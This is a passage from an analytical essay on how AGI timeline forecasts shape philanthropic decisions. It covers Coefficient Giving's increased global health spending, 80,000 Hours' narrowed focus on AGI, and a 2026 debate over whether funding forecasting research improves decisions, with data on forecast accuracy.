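Expected donations can increase spending just as a shorter timeline can. Suppose *h* stays at 5%, but the funder is sure that others will bring another $3 billion within five years. The best plan is then to treat the $4 billion as one pot and spend 5% of it, or $200 million, in the first year. Raising *h* to 20% would lead to the same first-year spending from the original $1 billion. So we can't tell from the size of Coefficient Giving's increase which reason produced it. Timelines alone would justify going from $175 million to $1 billion only if *h* rose almost sixfold, say from 5% to 29%, and nobody at the funder has published a change of mind that large.

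The funder's own standard for grants gives a better idea of how much the AI timeline mattered. In July it halved that standard for global health, so that it would now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. A simple example assumes that the funder could keep its last dollar for a few years. That dollar would then buy twice as much health as it does today if the new donors had not come, and half as much if they had come and funded the best programmes. Under these assumptions, spending now is better only if the chance of new donors is above two thirds. A 20% chance that AI will have removed the need for the money by then lowers that threshold to one half. The AI forecast would therefore lead a funder that put the chance of new donors at 60% to spend now instead of waiting.

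Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) described the amount of new money as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health. The funder thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

The two AI-related reasons could also both prove wrong. If AI stalls, the companies' shares will probably fall and transformative AI will be further off, so neither reason would have justified spending quickly. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, for example, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. The loss to global health would still be limited,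 because the money would have bought healthy years at $100 each.

In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell attributed its expansion to larger grants, cuts in foreign aid, a lower standard for cost-effectiveness and a research staff that had grown from 38 to 79 in two years. By July it had already committed over $400 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It expected substantial new donations but did not mention AI timelines.

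Later events also suggest that timelines played a small part. In July the funder called its increase a one-off surge, but on 30 November it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed this primarily to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster, which had been the third reason in July. He supported faster spending with the two arguments about future money and didn't mention AI timelines. He also wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as before, so he may have left out a secondary point. By then the funder had made about $373 million of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, well short of the $1 billion.

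Coefficient Giving's claim that AI timelines were one reason to buy bed nets is easy to believe, because it gave them only a modest role and had little to gain by citing them. Timelines probably made the funder somewhat more willing to rely on future donors, but it would very likely have increased its spending anyway.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

In March 2025, a shorter AGI timeline led 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity whose main resource was staff time, to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The first reason given in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The article cites the forecasts behind this view, including the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch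 AI's analysis of the limits to growth in computing, and the opinions of people inside the leading AI companies.

The charity planned to do almost no further research on careers unrelated to AI, though it would keep its existing articles online. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already agreed. The forecast seems mainly to have led the charity to put more effort into a cause it already favoured, as happened at Open Philanthropy in 2016.

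One reader objected, preferring a separate organisation for AI, and argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to be as effective as possible now. Another, who worked on AI full time, thought there was too much uncertainty for a central organisation to commit to one cause. A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the charity still had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website.

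After January 2026 the charity lengthened its forecast, replacing "AGI by 2030" in its explanation with "AGI within the next decade" and adding a note that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) records that the strategy stayed the same. That is reasonable if AGI within ten years is enough to justify the narrower focus. But the charity had also said it would need a fairly strong reason to change course again, so it may have kept the strategy partly to avoid another reorganisation.

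### Are other funders ignoring AGI?

Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, argued in August 2026 that funders outside AI were not acting as if AGI might be near. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, put the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. Conrad thought funders of animal welfare and global health were preparing well for the money AI might bring, but hardly at all for what AI might do to the problems they worked on. If AI speeds up research on growing meat from cells, for example, the main obstacle may become getting permission to sell it, so Conrad argued that funders should pay for work on regulation now.

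Conrad guessed that some neglected projects would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a funder's usual grants if transformative AI came fairly soon. Even if they did no good otherwise, they would be the better choice if the probability of AI coming that soon was above 10% for a project with the lower multiple, or 1% for one with the higher. Conrad put the probability of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 60%, so the exact timeline hardly matters to the argument. The argument depends on whether such projects exist, and Conrad offered only rough examples.

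In the discussion of *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, one reader found it strange to accept such short timelines and not consider moving into AI work. Conrad agreed that people should consider it, but expected most to stay where their experience was most useful. Someone replied that staying could do harm by drawing donors away from AI safety. Another reader liked the argument best where it did not rely on predicting AGI correctly, since funders could look for projects that would be valuable whether AGI came early or late.

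How much a funder loses by ignoring timelines depends on how soon its grants have an effect. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who worked on distributing bed nets made a complaint similar to Conrad's, but added that timelines made no difference to the daily work. A bed net starts protecting a child soon after it arrives, while persuading a country to eat less meat could take decades. A January 2025 reply to *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* suggested that animal charities might do best to bet on futures with transformative AI, because progress without it looked so difficult.

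Conrad compared this with the American election of 2024. Conrad says funders of global health and climate work knew that Donald Trump had about a 50% chance of winning, but most did not prepare for what he might cut. The election is a good example of a missed decision because its date was fixed and funders could have worked out which programmes were at risk. In the first half of 2026 alone, GiveWell spent around $50 million on urgent needs that the aid cuts had created.

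The case that funders have missed a decision about AGI is weaker. The forecasts were public and specific enough to be proved wrong, but a malaria or animal welfare funder could not tell from them what to do differently. Conrad also wrote the post quickly, was about 70% confident in some version of it, and knew animal welfare funders best. The most defensible complaint is that too few funders have paid anyone to work out what AGI would mean for their cause. This work would cost little and would be worth doing even at a 10% chance of AGI within a few years.

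Coefficient Giving had begun doing this before Conrad's post. By July it had invited proposals on what transformative AI could mean for global health. Mousa, who helps choose its global health causes, wrote that it was more interested in bringing new people into the area than in funding predefined research projects.

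## The 2026 dispute over whether forecasting research changes decisions

Some funders have also paid for forecasting itself, including websites that collect predictions, tournaments, and research into who predicts well. Much of this money comes from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that they should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he would have gained status if people thought forecasting was useful.

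### Abramovitch's argument

Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including tens of millions for FRI and millions a year for the prediction site Metaculus. He also guesses that people have spent thousands of working years on it.

He argues that this is enough for success to be visible by now. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets. Abramovitch knows of no case in which forecasting led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He concludes that the funding should end, because funders who back risky projects in the hope of a rare large success have to drop the ones that fail. He suspects the funding has continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

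He also argues that if forecasts were valuable, he would expect most of the money to go to teams answering important questions, but it has mostly gone to platforms and tools.

The argument is weakest where it infers no benefit from the lack of a visible one. Anyone can count malaria nets, but advice that changes how an official thinks leaves little trace. Still, a funder can't credit a project with benefits that nobody can detect. The $100 million is also already spent, so funding decisions should depend on what the next million would buy. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. If it spent $10 million of that on forecasting, the forecasts would cover their cost by making the other grants about 1% more valuable. FRI's chief executive made a similar argument without the figures. But almost any research could claim a gain that small, and someone still has to show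 that forecasting would produce it.

Abramovitch also treats several different activities as one. A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made many forecasting grants, partly agreed with him. The investigator thought paying for more precision was a waste, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. But the investigator also thought it was too early to judge forecasting teams inside influential institutions.

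At least one of the platforms has contributed to a decision. 80,000 Hours cited the combined forecast on Metaculus among its reasons for narrowing its work to AGI in 2025. Abramovitch was asking for evidence that forecasts improve decisions, and nobody has shown that this one did.

### Confidential influence

FRI's chief executive replied that most of the institute's influence on AI companies and security officials was confidential. The public evidence mainly showed that people had read the work. For example, the institute had presented to the Congressional Budget Office and been cited in the *International AI Safety Report* and major newspapers.

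The institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to judge the cases' value. That is better than no check, because funders can ask awkward questions. But Coefficient Giving has funded the institute and commissioned research from it, so it would partly be judging its own choices.

The influence, if real, might have been harmful. One critic thought the companies' policies were poor and suspected the institute of making them worse, because superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. The chief executive answered that the work with companies concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists mostly agreed. But both groups can still be wrong, as they were when they forecast dates for the virology test that proved too late.

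To give better evidence without breaking a confidence, the institute could ask decision-makers to write down their plans before and after seeing a forecast, then publish how many plans changed without naming anyone. If five out of twenty had changed, outsiders would learn more from that than from any list of important clients, though they would still not know whether the changes were improvements.

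### The benchmark grants

The chief executive did offer one case that outsiders can check. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. Some questions concerned *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing AI models. According to the chief executive, the forecasts implied that most existing benchmarks would be *saturated* within a few years, with models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. They also showed that progress on these benchmarks wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's impact. The institute was told that these findings had contributed to Open Philanthropy's call for better benchmarks in November 2023.

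The call, still on Coefficient Giving's website, supports the point about disagreement. Its footnotes cite the tournament to show that people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe made similar forecasts of benchmark scores. If a sceptic and a worried expert both expect a model to score 80%, that score won't change either one's mind.

Open Philanthropy's main argument in the call was that most benchmarks tested whether a model could answer self-contained questions. The funder wanted to know whether AI *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, could do difficult professional work. This argument did not depend on the tournament.

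The tournament is therefore a recorded but minor reason for the call. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the text, gave other reasons when she consulted colleagues beforehand. As Cotra (2023) recounts in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, she hoped that better measurements would convince people of short timelines, if those were correct, and would make it possible to require precautions once models reached certain abilities. She also expected the work to speed up AI development, but believed the benefits outweighed this harm. To check that most informed colleagues wouldn't want to stop her, she asked 47 senior people in AI safety for their views. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaning that way, and one leaned against.

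Open Philanthropy would probably have issued a call for benchmarks without the tournament, which is more likely to have affected what the call asked for. The request closely fits the tournament's finding: the funder wanted tests that would make a sceptic more open to the possibility of extreme risks if models did well, and a worried expert less worried if they did badly.

The call led to $25 million in grants. In a companion call for other research on AI's near-term effects, Coefficient Giving granted $2 million, some of it for a panel of experts to make forecasts. By early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected*, the British and American safety institutes had used benchmarks from the main call to test new models before release. These included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used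 in biology research. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so the new tests were at risk of saturation too.

They may also do less to settle the argument about AI risk than Open Philanthropy hoped. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reported more agreement on near-term progress than on risk. In a follow-up project, the institute had sceptical and worried forecasters study each other's arguments for 25 to 100 hours each, but the median pair remained 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer to one of the most informative questions that would resolve by 2030 could be expected to close only about 1.2 points of that gap on average, though a surprising answer could move people further.

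If the institute's tournament raised the chance of the call by 10 percentage points, it moved $2.5 million to benchmarks on average. The benefit is only the extra good this money did compared with what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. The case shows that a tournament can contribute to a decision, but this case alone would not justify spending tens of millions of dollars.

### How accurate the forecasts were

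Influence is worth having only if the forecasts are reasonably good. Most of the public ones about AI have erred in the same direction.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers Karnofsky had consulted before making AI a priority, ran a forecasting contest funded by Open Philanthropy. It covered two difficult benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the best model reached 68%. Cotra discusses both misses in *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

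The error on MATH was partly bad luck. Google's researchers published the 50% result one day before the deadline, and the best published score before that was about 7%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, so they were about three years off either way.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. He then published his own forecasts for 2023, which were much better. Both results fell near the middle of his ranges. People who know the field can apparently learn from a large error, at least about tests they follow closely.

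The 2022 tournament repeated the mistake. The probabilities below, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, are those that each group gave to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
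| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, four related questions are a small sample, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions whose answers were known. Both groups were also too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not overestimate how long everything would take.

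Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't beat the formula either. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than the others, so their accuracy on these questions is no guide to whose view of those risks to believe.

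The tournament's forecasts of spending were also poor. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. Training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million by March 2023.

Later forecasters have done better but still tended to expect too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, who underestimated AI companies' revenue. People who expected AGI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Cotra, who came third, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low, as she admits in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

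The Forecasting Research Institute's latest timelines will take much longer to check. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. If an expert whose median was 2050 under that assumption also saw a 10% chance of it not happening this century, their overall probability of it happening by 2050 would be 45%.

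Given the record, those dates are probably too late, but it is hard to say by how much. The milestone is demanding because a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it. Experts have also overestimated some kinds of progress. In a 2016 survey, they expected robotics and game-playing milestones too early, though they expected language abilities too late.

Whether such errors would have misled anyone depends on the threshold, meaning how likely an event must be before preparing for it is worthwhile. Imagine an education ministry in 2022 deciding whether to prepare for AI that could win gold at the Olympiad within three years. If its threshold was 5%, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% would have led it to prepare, which was the right choice, while the superforecasters' 2.3% would have led it not to. A ministry with a threshold of 1% would have prepared on either forecast, and one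 with a threshold of 30% would not have prepared on either. The usual advice to trust people with the best general record would have led the first ministry to the wrong choice and made no difference to the other two.

FRI's chief executive admits being underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI, and wants the institute to find people who are better at it. Publishing the errors has some value, because an official who knows that a panel's forecasts are usually too low can adjust for that. Abramovitch could fairly reply that an official who knows enough about the subject to correct the forecast could manage without it.

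### Why officials ignore good forecasts

Better accuracy might not help much if nobody acts on the forecasts. The director of the Swift Centre, which trains organisations in forecasting, used to be a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury and led its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. The director thinks forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that no decision-maker has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and people who build AI forecasting tools have told the director that users want help finding the right questions more than a probability.

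Even a forecast that answers a useful question may not reach the minister. Advice passes through senior officials and the minister's private office, and the director expects them to send a forecast back as too technical if it is only a percentage. Some ministers the director worked with could not read a graph properly.

The director thinks numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Two officials can both call an event "likely" and never discover that one means 50% and the other 90%. Once they give figures, they can look for the assumption they disagree on. The investigator at Founders Pledge heard much the same from people inside institutions, most of whom saw good forecasts as a by-product of clearer thinking.

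This is a good reason for officials to use probabilities, but not every disagreement is worth an hour of their time. If the government should act at any probability above 20%, officials whose estimates are 50% and 90% already agree on what to do, but if it should act only above 70%, their disagreement affects the decision. Accuracy still matters too, since somebody has to decide which official to believe.

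The Swift Centre sells the kind of workshop its director recommends, so the director has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. But the complaint about funding is specific. A few years ago, the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were interested in such workshops, but the director could not find a funder to cover the six months needed to get through their purchasing procedures. Funders preferred to pay for research into why governments weren't using forecasts.

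Two governments have run their own forecasting platforms, both of which have since closed. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar opened in 2020, and about 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts on it in its first year, according to *The Economist*. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years from 2010.

Poor accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the American market closed. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the market with the agencies' own written reports on the same questions and found that the market's probabilities were on average about 11 percentage points closer to what happened. But a market mostly gives a number, without the reasons a report would include. FRI's chief executive notes that prediction markets also discourage people from sharing their reasoning, since traders profit from knowing things that others don't.

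The closures are some of the best evidence for Abramovitch's side. These governments already had forecasters, software and a supply of questions, and they still let the platforms close. That may have been a mistake, but it is hard to argue that officials only needed access to better probabilities.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Powerless Predictions* that many people forecast AI progress and many campaign for AI policies, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy. Leicht's examples come from the safety campaigns of 2023 and 2024. Campaigners did not prepare for the growing economic value of AI, which gave governments a reason to resist regulation, or for the polarisation that led to the repeal of Biden's executive order. They also backed compute thresholds that were becoming less precise, which Leicht thinks contributed to the veto of a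 Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

The example of compute thresholds is convincing, since anyone who expected algorithms to keep improving could have foreseen that problem. The other examples are less convincing, because someone could have been right about the pace of AI without knowing how France would behave at a summit or who would win an American election. Campaigners needed political forecasts as well as technical ones. Leicht may be overestimating the political advantage of being good at predicting AI.

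### Four proposed remedies

FRI's chief executive favours conditional forecasts, but these are easy to misread. Suppose that the threat of a cyberattack is high in half of all years, and that the government adopts emergency rules in 80% of those years and 20% of the others. The rules reduce the risk of a serious attack from 40% to 30% when the threat is high, and from 10% to 5% when it is low. An accurate forecaster would put the chance of an attack at 25% in years with the rules and 16% in years without them. The rules appear to raise the risk, even though they lower it at both threat levels, because the government adopts them mostly when the threat is high.

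To avoid this, forecasters have to estimate what would happen if the government imposed the rules regardless of the threat. Nobody can fully check such an estimate, because only one of the two policies will be in force in any given year. The institute's 2025 survey on biological risk has the same limitation.

The Swift Centre proposes starting with the user's decision and then writing the forecasting question. This is the easiest change to make and the one most likely to prevent useless forecasts. The Animal Welfare Fund already forecasts the outcomes of its grants. Its grantmakers need those forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. The method is harder to use for large risks, where officials may not know what to ask, and it takes time from busy senior people. Users who set the questions can also choose ones that will support a decision already made.

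Leicht wants policy organisations to each bet on one scenario. An organisation that expects AI to take many jobs would build alliances with trade unions now, so that it has credibility when the layoffs come. It might become irrelevant if something else happened first, but Leicht accepts that risk because other organisations would have prepared for the other outcomes.

The plan depends on those organisations making different bets. Suppose there are five equally likely futures and five organisations. A specialised organisation has a 50% chance of getting its policy adopted if the future it bet on arrives and no chance otherwise, while a generalist has a 10% chance whatever happens. Five generalists acting independently would have about a 41% chance of at least one success, and five specialists with different bets would have a 50% chance. If all five specialists bet on the same future, the chance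 would fall to 19%. People who read the same forecasts and apply to the same funders could easily make the same bet.

The most ambitious remedy is to have AI make the forecasts. FRI's chief executive expects this to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Officials could ask the exact question they cared about, supply confidential documents and get a detailed explanation. They could also get answers to thousands of conditional questions, which would tire human forecasters.

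AI systems largely match expert human forecasters in accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares 11 analyses and includes an AI system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. That test used questions whose answers were already known, so the system's searches may have turned up some of the answers. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed reports that superforecasters expected AI to overtake them soon, and argued for combining the two, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems in a Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August 2026, but the result was a statistical tie. Combining human and AI forecasts might still produce better results than using either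 alone.

Cheap AI forecasts weaken both Abramovitch's complaint about cost and the case for funding more platforms and tournaments for human forecasters. They would be most useful with the Swift Centre's approach, because an official could try twenty versions of a question in an afternoon and keep the one whose answer might change the decision. AI could also write the reasoned memo that a private office is willing to pass on. If it supplied only percentages, officials would still have the same reason to send them back.
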